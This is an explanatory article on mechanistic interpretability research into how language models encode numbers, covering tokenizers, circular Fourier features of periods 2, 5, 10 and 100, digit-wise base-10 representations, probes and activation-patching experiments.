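# How language models encode numbers: periodic, digit-wise and magnitude representations

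## What does it mean for a language model to represent a number?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When the text contains the number 47, the network converts it into a vector, an ordered list of a few thousand decimal values, and everything it then does with the number is arithmetic on vectors. Researchers have found that the vectors for different numbers form a regular arrangement. In some directions, numbers with the same last digit lie close together, and in others, numbers of similar size do. This arrangement emerges as the model trains on text, without anyone designing it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers the computations inside neural networks, try to describe the arrangement and work out what the model does with it.

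Given the prompt "47+38=", a model should continue with 85. The sum is easy but involves a carry, since 7 and 8 make 15. Each stage of the model's processing helps produce the answer.

### From the prompt to the answer

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text in the model's vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B is an open model that Meta released in 2024, with about 8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Its tokenizer splits "47+38=" into four tokens: "47", "+", "38" and "=". The model then looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding. The embedding does not depend on context, so "47" has the same one in a sum, a price or a street address.

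Llama, like nearly every model in this line of research, is a transformer, a network built as a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to a running vector at every token position, the residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

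where h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, a(l) is what attention contributes and m(l) is what the MLP contributes. Since layers add to the vector and do not replace it, the content of 47's embedding can survive for many layers, unless a later layer cancels it, while new information builds up in other directions of the same vector.

Attention moves information between positions. A position can read from itself and from earlier positions but not from later ones (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*), so the vector at "47" contains no information about the 38 that follows. The model produces the answer at the last position, "=", so information about both numbers has to reach that position. The MLP works on each position separately. It computes thousands of weighted sums of the vector's entries, passes each through a nonlinear function, and turns the results back into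 a vector. Each unit that computes and transforms one of these sums is called a neuron. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced arithmetic questions through GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. They found that attention in the middle layers carries the operands to the last token, and that MLP layers there produce information about the result.

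After the final layer, the model converts the vector at "=" into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. Llama gets the sum right if "85" has the highest logit. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through three open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. The models write no intermediate steps in this test, so they add 47 and 38 inside the vectors, in a single pass through the layers.

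### How tokenizers cut numbers

Older tokenizers split numbers somewhat arbitrarily. The standard method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that in GPT-3's tokenizer, a number such as 710 may have its own token while 711 has none, and four-digit numbers are split in different places. GPT-J's tokenizer is also of this kind, and has a single token for each integer from 0 to 361, at least when a space comes before the number.

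Newer tokenizers split numbers by a fixed rule. Llama 3 has one token for every number from 0 to 999. Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2 use one token per digit, and so do Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the overview in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). The number 100 takes one more token than 99 in Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Microsoft's Phi, but not in Llama 3, according to token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). With closed commercial models, outsiders can often only count tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the count goes up at the first, fourth and seventh digits of a long number, and so on. This is consistent with three digits per token, though the counts do not show where one token ends and the next begins.

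When a tokenizer splits numbers into chunks of three digits, the end it starts from also matters. GPT-4's tokenizer starts from the left and splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. The tokenizer described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) starts from the right and produces 1, 234 and 567, so the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units.

Tokenization determines where in the network to look for a number. In Llama 3, the token "47" has its own embedding, which can store facts about 47 before any layer has run. Mistral 7B splits 47 into two tokens, so it starts with no single vector for the number. The vector at "4" is the same whether the text continues as 47, 471 or "4 apples", and attention can combine the digits of 47 only at the "7". Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, therefore took their vectors from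 the last digit's position. They studied Mistral 7B alongside Llama 3 8B because a digit-by-digit tokenizer might itself cause a model to encode numbers digit by digit. Most other experiments avoid the issue by using only numbers that fit in one token, so much of the evidence concerns integers below 1,000, and a good part of it concerns integers below 100.

### Circles, digits or a line

There are three main candidates for what the vector of 47 contains.

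- **Circles.** Each circle records the remainder after division by some number, so 47 sits at 1 on the circle for 2, at 2 on the circle for 5 and at 7 on the circle for 10.
- **Digits.** The vector holds the 4 and the 7 separately, each as a position on a ten-step circle of its own.
- **A line.** Along some direction larger numbers lie further out, with 47 beyond 38 and short of 85.

The line is the most intuitive of these representations. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes it as an internal ruler and argues that language models use a group of circles instead. But a model could combine the representations. The remainder after division by 10 is the units digit, so for 47, circles and digits both encode the 7 and differ only in how they encode the 4. A vector with thousands of entries also has room for a line.

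Addition works differently in the three encodings. On a circle with period 10, adding 7 and 8 gives 5 without a carry. A digit-wise encoding has to carry the 1 into the tens. On a line, if the encoding is slightly imprecise, a sum of 85 could as easily be read as 84 or 86.

### How researchers look inside

The simplest tool is the probe, a small model that researchers train to read a value from a vector while the language model stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds the results. A good one, trained on the vectors of many other numbers, returns something close to 47 when given the vector for 47. A circular probe computes two such sums, treats them as the coordinates of a point in a plane and measures the point's angle. If it is trained to read the units digit, the angle for 47 should be 252 degrees, or seven tenths of a full turn.

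Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. Kantamneni and Tegmark applied it to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 after the first layer, and along the top direction the numbers lay roughly in order on a straight line. Because PCA needs no target value, it can reveal structure that nobody thought to look for, but a direction with a lot of variation need not affect the model's answer.

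For that, researchers have to interfere with the model. In activation patching they copy internal activity from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for the running sum goes like this:

1. Run the model on "47+38=" and save the vector at "47" after some layer.
2. Run it on "12+38=", where the answer is 50, and overwrite the vector at "12" with the saved one.
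3. See how far the logit for 85 has risen.

A rise indicates that the saved vector was sufficient to restore the original answer. Copying the other way, from the 12 run into the 47 run, tests whether the vector was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two results can differ. For example, if two components can each do a job alone, disrupting only one of them doesn't change the answer.

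Patching is more informative when researchers replace only part of the vector at "47", such as its coordinates on one circle or along one line. Replacing the whole vector before the first layer would teach us little, since it is equivalent to typing a different number. Kantamneni and Tegmark replace the real vector with one computed from their own formula for 47, so the model answers correctly only if the formula captures the information required.

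Ablation removes activity without replacing it with another number's activity. For example, one can set the coordinates on the circle for 10 to their average over all numbers and check whether the units digit of the answer becomes wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda consider averages slightly better than zeros because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

Probing, patching and ablation all require access to a model's internal vectors, and patching also takes many runs, so most studies use open models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. But in *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, and could read a number's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the embeddings. This result doesn't show what the later layers of large models do with the remainders.

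### Readable, shaped and used

"The model represents 47 on a circle" can mean that a probe can recover the value, that the vectors for numbers lie in order around a circle, or that the model uses the circle, so that moving a vector along it changes the answer to match its new position. In some clear cases, one of these claims is true and the next is not.

A value can be readable along a direction that the model does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear probes for people's years of birth in Llama-2-7B. The probe with the smallest reading error relied on directions in which the vectors hardly vary. When the researchers patched along it from one person to another, the predicted decade of birth came out no nearer to the second person's than with no patch at all. A probe with a penalty on large weights read the year less accurately, yet patching along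 its direction cut the error roughly in half. (The researchers measured reading error on the same names that they had used for fitting, which flatters the unpenalised probe.)

Number embeddings can also have a periodic pattern even when a linear classifier can't recover the last digit from them. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text, and the embeddings of both repeated strongly with period 10. A linear classifier recovered the last digit well from the transformer's embeddings but did no better than guessing on the LSTM's. When the LSTM's embeddings were grouped by last digit, the ten groups had different averages, but the embeddings within each group were so scattered that the groups overlapped.

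The gap between a representation's shape and how the model uses it is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because a clean circle in a plot looks like a mechanism. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does the addition with the same machinery it uses for plain sums, rather than by going halfway round the circle. When they patched the relevant part of the vector from "6+8=" into other questions about months, the model switched its answer to February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions correctly. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) report in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that the number vectors in Qwen2.5-7B lie on a curve, but that the model picks the larger of two numbers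 using a single straight direction.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises Harding's 2023 philosophical account of representation, which has three conditions: the activity carries information about a property, the system uses that information, and the activity could in principle misrepresent the property. The first condition corresponds to readability. A successful patch induces misrepresentation, since the model then answers 85 to the prompt 12+38. Shape has no counterpart in Harding's account and is an additional claim about geometry.

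Harding defines use relative to a particular task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. For numbers, it still seems right to specify the task. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula, which combines circles with a line, captures more of what GPT-J needs for addition than an equally large set of PCA directions does, but less of what it needs for integer division, even though the number vectors come from the same model.

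## How can a set of circles encode an integer?

A Fourier feature of period T is a pair of directions in a model's vector space. The number n has the coordinate cos(2πn/T) along the first direction and sin(2πn/T) along the second, which places it on a circle. Adding 1 to n moves the point 360/T degrees around the circle. The point returns to its start after T steps, so numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T share a point.

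Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the numbers in GPT-J with four circles, of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. If every circle has a radius of 1, the positions of 47 are:

| Period | Remainder of 47 | Angle | Coordinates | Distance between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 1.18 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 0.62 |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° | (−0.98, 0.19) | 0.06 |

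The circle of period 2 is just two points on a line, one for even numbers and one for odd, because its sine coordinate is always zero.

### Why one circle is not enough

The last column gives the straight-line distance from n to n+1, which is 2 sin(π/T). On the period-100 circle, 47 is 0.06 away from 46 and 48. An error of 0.1 in its position, perhaps from unrelated information stored in the same directions, is enough to turn it into 45 or 49. On the period-10 circle, the same error is about a sixth of a step, so the units digit is still readable.

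Short periods have the opposite weakness, ambiguity. The period-10 circle puts 7, 17, 47 and 97 on the same point. The period-100 circle separates them, and a rough reading is enough to tell them apart because numbers ten apart are 0.62 apart on it, the same distance as consecutive integers on the period-10 circle. The number can be recovered from both circles together despite an error of up to about 0.3 on each, whereas an error of just over 0.03 can give the wrong number if only the period-100 circle is used.

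Adding the circles for 2 and 5 allows for a larger error in the long circle. Suppose the long circle gives 47, plus or minus 5. A remainder of 2 on the circle for 5 leaves 42, 47 and 52, and a remainder of 1 on the circle for 2 leaves only 47. Goodfire calls it an open question why a model with a period-100 circle also has smaller ones, and suggests the likely reason is that large circles are imprecise.

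In GPT-J, circles with longer periods tend to have larger radii, which spaces neighbouring numbers on them more widely. But the period-100 circle would need about ten times the radius of the period-10 circle to match its spacing. If every circle had a radius of 1, 47 would be much closer to 57 (0.62 away, all of it on the period-100 circle) than to 48 (2.40 away, across all four circles). Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-J's vectors for every pair of numbers below 100 after the first layer. The similarity rose and fell with a period of 10.

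Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested how short and long periods contribute to a model's answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to add numbers up to 260, then filtered the output of its layers so that only one wave remained. The model's answer was correctly even or odd 99.59% of the time when that wave had period 2. When they kept only a wave of period 520, long enough to cover every possible answer, the model was wrong more than 96% of the time, but its answers clustered around the right number.

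A straight line has the same problem as a circle with a long period. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). But adding positions along this line gave the correct answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. They conjecture that the circles work as an error-correcting code.

### Finding the periods

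None of this says which periods a model has. To find them, researchers take one entry of the embedding and follow its value through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the value is high for even numbers and low for odd ones, it matches a wave of period 2. The discrete Fourier transform measures how well such a sequence matches each of a fixed list of waves. Fu and colleagues write it as

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn), summed over n from 0 to N−1,

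where e(n) is the embedding of n and N is how many numbers there are. The frequency ν takes the values k/N for whole numbers k, so the available periods are N/k. The complex exponential combines a cosine with a sine, which means that it doesn't matter where the wave starts. Squaring the size of the result for each entry and adding over all entries gives the power at that period, and a spike is a period with visibly more power than its neighbours.

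Zhou and colleagues applied this transform to GPT-2-XL's embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520 and found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which is where the finding for pretrained language models originated. They label the spectrum as coming from the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning on addition could have produced the spikes. It probably didn't, because the embeddings of other pretrained models had similar patterns, while the same network trained on addition from scratch had none. Fu and colleagues have since found the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in much newer models, including GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.

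The spike at 2.5 can appear even though 2.5 is not a whole number, because a pattern that repeats every ten numbers need not be a smooth wave. Fourier analysis builds such a pattern from a wave of period 10 and its harmonics, which have periods of 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 (10 divided by 2, 3, 4 and 5). On the circle of period 2.5, adding 1 to a number moves it 144 degrees, so the remainders after division by 5 appear in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. This circle holds the same information as the circle of period 5, but it puts 47 and 48 further apart, at 1.90 instead of 1.18. The remaining harmonic, 3.33, did not stand out in GPT-2-XL's embeddings, but it did in the layer outputs of a copy that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on multiplication.

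The method's results can depend on how many numbers are analysed, as Kantamneni and Tegmark report for GPT-J. Its vectors for the 360 numbers from 0 to 359 have a clear spike at period 2, but the spike disappears when one more number is added. The model is the same, so the cause must lie in the analysis, and the list of available periods explains most of it. With 360 numbers, k = 180 gives a period of exactly 2. With 361, k would have to be 180.5, halfway between two available waves. A pure even-odd pattern then has only about 64% of its amplitude at the nearest wave, and the rest leaks into others, which can hide a modest spike. Periods 5 and 10 are affected less, because 361/5 and 361/10 are close to whole numbers. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by using waves that fit a length of 520, which is a multiple of all four of their periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark list the sensitivity as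 a limitation and rely on other evidence for period 2, such as patching experiments in which period 2 affects the answer.

Long periods are harder to establish. A Fourier transform over 360 numbers has no wave of period 100; the nearest are 120 and 90. Any quantity that rises with n also produces power at long periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark included 100 partly because the power there was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

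Probes can test any period directly. For every period from 1 to 150, Feucht and colleagues trained a sine probe and a cosine probe to recover the sum's position on the circle from Llama 3.1 8B's vector at the last token of prompts such as "47+38=". The probes did this reliably for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All six divide 100, but 4 and 25 also divide 100 and are not on the list.

Some models also encode periods other than the decimal ones. Fu and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read remainders from the embeddings of eight pretrained models. This is a more direct test than the spectrum, since a spike in the spectrum doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can read the remainders. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For division by 7, seven of the models scored close to 0 or below, but DeepSeek-V3, the largest at 671 billion parameters, scored 84. For division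 by 3, Llama 3 8B scored 99.8 and GPT-2 was no better than chance.

### Recovering the whole number

If the waves together identify a number, a probe built on them should return the number itself and not only its remainders. An ordinary classifier won't work here because it learns each class from examples, and a model has only one embedding for 47. If that embedding is left out of training, the classifier has no class for 47.

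Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, got round this with a table of waves. Their probe works as follows:

1. A learned matrix W_in reduces the embedding x to 100 entries.
2. A fixed table S holds the values of sine and cosine waves of many frequencies for every integer from 0 to 999. A second learned matrix, W_out, turns each integer's values into 100 entries as well.
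3. The probe scores each integer by how well its entries match the reduced embedding, and returns the integer with the highest score.

The scores are (W_out S)ᵀ(W_in x). The waves determine the entries for 47, so the probe can return 47 without being trained on its embedding. The researchers trained the probe 20 times, each time holding out a different part of the numbers, and tested it with all 1,000 numbers as possible answers. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers.

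Kadlčík and colleagues' probe read the real embeddings almost perfectly for nearly every model they tested from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. In Llama 3 1B it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, and adjusting these four embeddings to fit the pattern made the model's arithmetic with them somewhat more accurate. Earlier work used a linear probe to estimate a number's logarithm, and its low accuracy suggested that models store numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík and colleagues show that much of this imprecision came from the linear probe.

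They also compared their probe with three others, which fitted a straight line, fitted a logarithmic scale, or replaced the table of waves with binary digits. The wave probe was consistently the most accurate, which supports the claim that a sum of waves fitted to some numbers predicts the embeddings of others. Kadlčík and colleagues also take this to contradict the view that models encode numbers linearly, but their test was too strict to show that. They counted an answer as correct only if it rounded to the exact integer, so on a scale of 1,000 the line had to be accurate to within half a unit. A model could encode numbers along a line and still fail this test. The comparison with binary digits also doesn't settle which periods matter, because ten digits cover every number below 1,000, while the table of waves is much richer.

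OLMo 2 32B is the exception. The sinusoidal probe did badly on it, and its embeddings had little of the other models' wave-like regularity. Yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong, a lower error rate than any of the smaller OLMo 2 models. Either it adds without periodic number vectors, or its layers build them from irregular embeddings. The probe can't distinguish the two because it read only the embeddings.

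### Other models, other layers, ordinary text

In October 2025, several of the same researchers followed up with *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al.), which first compared the number embeddings of eight models from the same three families. For each model, they measured how similar every number's embedding is to every other's, then checked whether the pattern of similarities matched between models. In every pair of models, the patterns matched better for numbers than for 1,000 random tokens, though the Phi models were less closely aligned with the rest. They also ranked the waves in each model by strength, and the 63 strongest were the same in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little, but with about 500 possible waves, eight models would be very unlikely to agree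 on 63 by chance.

The 2025 sinusoidal probe could mix many frequencies into each of its 100 entries. A later, stricter version makes each entry a single sine wave, and training sets only its frequency, amplitude and starting point. It read numbers from every layer of six models, in recipes, legal dates, maths problems and medical codes, and was tested on numbers it had not seen in training. Both sinusoidal probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases. Accuracy was lower mainly in the first and last layers, where numeric information is spread over many features that also carry information about language. In the middle layers, a few features carry all the numeric information.

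According to Štefánik and colleagues, all earlier studies had used isolated numbers or artificial arithmetic prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary text, although one trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts. A direction found with prompts like "47+38=" may therefore be partly specific to such prompts.

A probe trained on a single layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked well on most other layers, again except the first and last. In all six models, probes trained on all layers but one came close to 100% accuracy on the missing layer, as long as it was an intermediate one. Štefánik and colleagues attribute this consistency mainly to the residual stream, so a probe that works at two layers may be decoding the same information twice.

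The word "universal" in their title refers to three families of mostly English-language models, all of which have a single token for each number up to 999. They lacked the hardware to test models above 30 billion parameters, so they did not retest OLMo 2 32B.

### Comparison with residue number systems

Computer scientists have long used remainders to store integers. A residue number system, as *Modern Computer Arithmetic* (2010) defines it, represents an integer by its remainders after division by several numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that each list of remainders belongs to exactly one non-negative integer below the product of the divisors. With divisors 3, 5 and 7, whose product is 105, the number 47 becomes (2, 2, 5) and 38 becomes (2, 3, 3). Adding the two remainders for each divisor and dropping multiples of that divisor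 gives (1, 0, 1), which represents 85. No carry passes from one remainder to the next, so a computer can do all the additions in parallel.

*Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) describes a designed system similar to the circles in language models. It stores a remainder after division by m as angles that are multiples of 2π/m, spread over a long vector. It then multiplies the vectors for different divisors entry by entry. GPT-J instead keeps its circles in mostly separate directions and adds them.

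The bigger difference from a standard residue number system is that the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 share factors, which is why Goodfire calls the scheme a variant. The circles for 2 and 5 together determine the last digit, so the circle for 10 adds no information, and in principle the circle for 100 makes the other three redundant. These four periods can therefore distinguish only 100 integers, whereas four coprime periods of similar size could distinguish thousands.

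In return, the set of circles tolerates errors. In a residue number system with moduli 3, 5 and 7, changing the last remainder of 47 from 5 to 6 changes the result to 62. A one-step error in reading a model's period-100 circle changes 47 only to 48, which doesn't match the positions on the other three circles.

The numbers 47 and 147 occupy the same point on all four circles, so separating them requires something else, such as a circle of period 1,000 or the straight line that Kantamneni and Tegmark include in their formula. Feucht and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in Llama 3.1 8B. When they patched the part of the vector that holds the sum from "six months after August" into plain addition prompts, the probability of 14 went up, as they expected, but so did that of 114. They suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds when it works with months, since those sums are always small.

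## Are numbers stored digit by digit in base 10?

Levy and Geva argue that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B store each decimal digit of a number on its own ten-step circle, so 47 and 147 would differ only on the circle for the hundreds. They start from the mistakes that Llama makes.

### Mistakes that change a single digit

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 additions of seven numbers, with sums below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, it is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. If the model added values along a slightly noisy line, its most common mistakes should be near misses like 834. In additions of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o rarely fails at sums this short, so Levy and Geva gave it fifteen numbers to add, and most of its errors were also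 multiples of 10.

They also asked Llama 3 8B for the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. The model got 8% of pairs wrong when the hundreds digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 6% when the units digit differed. If the model represented numbers as points on a line, the pairs with different hundreds digits should have been the easiest to compare, because they are the furthest apart.

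These results are evidence against a noisy line used alone, but not against circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 833 and 633 share a point on all four circles, so a model that relies on a rough sense of size to choose between them will sometimes miss by 200. If the model misreads the period-100 circle and the shorter circles then correct the last digit, it can miss by 10. Zhou and colleagues produced such errors in their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL by filtering long waves out of the MLP outputs, which made the model miss by 10, 50 or 100. When they instead filtered short waves out of the attention outputs, it missed by less than 6. GPT-J's errors are also mostly multiples of 10.

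The 80% figure is also inconclusive, because an error of exactly 100 changes only the hundreds digit, and an error of exactly 10 changes only the tens digit about nine times out of ten.

### One probe per digit

To look inside the models, Levy and Geva ran the numbers up to 2,000 through them and saved the vector at the last token after every layer. They trained a circular probe for each digit position on 1,800 of the numbers and tested it on the other 200. For a digit t in base b, training looks for a matrix P with two rows that brings Ph as close as possible to

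(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)),

where h is the saved vector. The angle of Ph, multiplied by b/2π, then gives the digit. A number counted as correct only if the probes got all its digits right.

In base 10, the probes' accuracy averaged 0.91 for Llama 3 8B and 0.92 for Mistral 7B across the layers from layer 3 onwards. In Mistral's best layer, the probes read every test number correctly. Accuracy stayed below 0.2 in most of the other bases, which served as a control. When Levy and Geva treated the whole number as one digit in base 2,000, the probe was right less than 1% of the time.

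The last result is weaker evidence against a stored value than it looks, because neighbouring numbers are only 0.003 apart on a circle of radius 1 with 2,000 steps. Kadlčík et al. and Štefánik et al. later showed that probes combining many waves do recover whole numbers, so the failure is specific to using a single circle for the entire value.

The advantage of base 10 is harder to dismiss, but it could arise without stored digits. A number's last digit in base 9 is its remainder after division by 9, which Fu and colleagues could barely read from Llama 3 8B's embeddings (10.5 on their scale from 0 to 100). The remainder after division by 5, which is the last digit in base 5, scored 100. Base 5 also did best among the bases other than 10 in Levy and Geva's test.

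The probes were not trained on number words, but at layer 14 of Llama 3 8B they still decoded 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty" correctly. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a Gemma model working on arithmetic problems had clusters for the ten digits, which were arranged in a circle in the deeper layers.

### Turning a digit by half a circle

Rotating a digit half a turn on a ten-step circle adds 5 to it without carrying, so rotating the tens digit of 375 should give 325. Levy and Geva tested this on Llama 3 8B with prompts like "375+0=", which the model normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3, they flipped the signs of the vector's coordinates along the two directions of one digit's probe, then let the model continue. They did this for every number from 0 to 999 and for each digit position.

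| Digit edited | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" includes answers in which the digit changed but was one step from its target. A comparable edit along a single linear direction gave the exact number in under 1% of cases, compared with 0.1% for choosing a random number below 1,000.

A stricter baseline would be an edit that randomizes one digit and leaves the other two unchanged. By chance, it would give the exact number 10% of the time and land within one step of it 30% of the time. Exact rates of 10 to 15% therefore show mainly that the edit can change one digit without disturbing the others. The rate of close answers, about 50%, is better evidence that the digit moves towards the opposite side of its circle.

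Most edits still missed the exact target, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the causal results as limited. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold the number in a second form elsewhere, or may have moved some of the information before layer 3. They also had to multiply the reversed coordinates by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. This scaling probably pushed the vector far outside its normal range.

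Another possible cause is that the edit reverses only one wave. Changing 7 to 2 also means changing odd to even, but if the model has a separate even-odd direction, the edit leaves it at "odd". The model might then output 1 or 3, which would count as close.

### Writing digits as waves

For the units digit, the digit account and the Fourier account are nearly the same. Any quantity f that depends only on the units digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can be built from a constant, a wave of period 10 and that wave's harmonics, which have periods 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. The constant has one coefficient, periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 2.5 have two each, and period 2 has one because it has no sine part. That makes ten coefficients for the ten values f(0) to f(9). Since the waves are independent, exactly one choice of coefficients reproduces f, and no other period can appear in it.

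Fu and colleagues prove a matching result for embeddings. Suppose we average the embeddings of all numbers that share a last digit, which gives ten averages. The variance among these averages equals the total power at these five periods divided by the number of embeddings. Spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 therefore mean that the average embedding depends on the last digit.

A digit circle uses only period 10, but a model can arrange its digits differently. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a transformer trained on multiplication that represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. Periods 10, 5 and 2 are enough to reconstruct this shape. Each digit is directly across from the digit on the other pentagon that differs from it by 5, so 7 is across from 2, whereas on a digit circle the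 neighbours of 7 are 6 and 8.

The two accounts part ways at the tens digit, which changes only once every ten numbers. On a circle for the tens digit, the numbers from 40 to 49 share a single point. On a smooth circle of period 100, each number moves on by 3.6 degrees:

| Number | Circle for the tens digit | Smooth circle of period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 144° | 144° |
| 47 | 144° | 169.2° |
| 49 | 144° | 176.4° |
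| 50 | 180° | 180° |

The stepped circle also repeats every 100 numbers, so we can break it into waves of period 100/k. Only k = 1, 9, 11, 19, 21 and so on contribute, with amplitude

sin(π/10) / (10 sin(πk/100)).

This gives amplitudes of 0.98 at period 100, 0.11 at period 11.1 and 0.09 at period 9.1. Power is the square of amplitude, so about 97% of it is at period 100, and the stepped circle is almost identical to the smooth one.

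Levy and Geva's experiments therefore can't distinguish digit-by-digit storage from a smooth circle with period 100. A probe trained on tens digits would also work on a smooth circle, because its best fit places every number from 40 to 49 within 0.45 of 4, so they all round to 4. Half a turn on the smooth circle adds 50 to the last two digits, wrapping around at 100, so 375 becomes 325, just as the digit account predicts. Levy and Geva also averaged Llama 3 8B's vectors over all numbers with the same tens digit and found the ten averages in a circular pattern, but averaging a smooth circle this way also gives ten evenly spaced points.

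### Tests that could separate the accounts

Several measurements would give different results under the two accounts:

- **Gaps.** With the units waves removed, a stepped code puts 49 much further from 50 than from 48. On a smooth circle, the gaps are equal.
- **Probe errors.** On a smooth circle, a probe for the tens digit should fail mostly on numbers that end in 0 or 9, which lie closest to the boundary between two digits.
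- **Mixed patches.** Researchers could copy 49's position on the long circle into the vector for 21. A digit code then holds a 4 and a 1, which makes 41. A smooth code holds "about 49" and "ends in 1", and the nearest such number is 51.

Some existing results offer indirect evidence. When Kantamneni and Tegmark left numbers out of their fit to GPT-J's vectors and projected them onto it afterwards, the numbers landed in their expected places along a continuous curve, which favours a smooth circle in that model. The periods that Feucht and colleagues could read reliably from Llama 3.1 8B fit the digit account rather well. Three of them (2, 5 and 10) are the main periods of the units digit, and the other three (20, 50 and 100) are ten times those, as expected if the model treated the units and tens digits alike. But probes for smooth waves can't show whether the representation of the tens digit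 changes in steps.

Remainders after division by 3 rule out a code made of separate digits alone, at least in Llama 3 8B's embeddings. Suppose that the vector of a two-digit number is the sum of one part that depends on the tens digit and another that depends on the units digit. Any linear score s computed from the vector then splits into the same two parts, and

s(12) + s(21) = s(11) + s(22),

because each side contains the contributions of a 1 and a 2 in the tens and of a 1 and a 2 in the units. No such score can be high for 12 and 21, which are multiples of 3, and low for 11 and 22, which aren't. Similar reasoning shows that a linear classifier choosing among the three possible remainders must get at least 9 numbers in every 100 wrong. Fu and colleagues' classifier got fewer than 2 in 1,000 wrong. The embeddings may contain separate digits, but they must contain something else as well.

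Stronger causal evidence for digit-wise encoding comes from the layers that compute a sum. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for MLP neurons whose activity depends on the sub-sum at one digit position, such as 7+1 in the units of 347+231. They then ran the model on this sum (answer 578), but set the units neurons to their activity from 261+512 (answer 773). If these neurons control only the units digit, the model's answer should change to 573.

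In Llama 3 8B, the answer matched the expected mixture exactly in 51% of additions for the units neurons, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were about half that in Llama 3 70B. When the second sum involved a carry, the swap usually transferred the new units digit without adding the extra 1 to the tens, so Baeumel and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network probably handle carrying. The experiment supports digit-by-digit processing of the result, but neurons driven by waves of period 10 would also change only the units digit.

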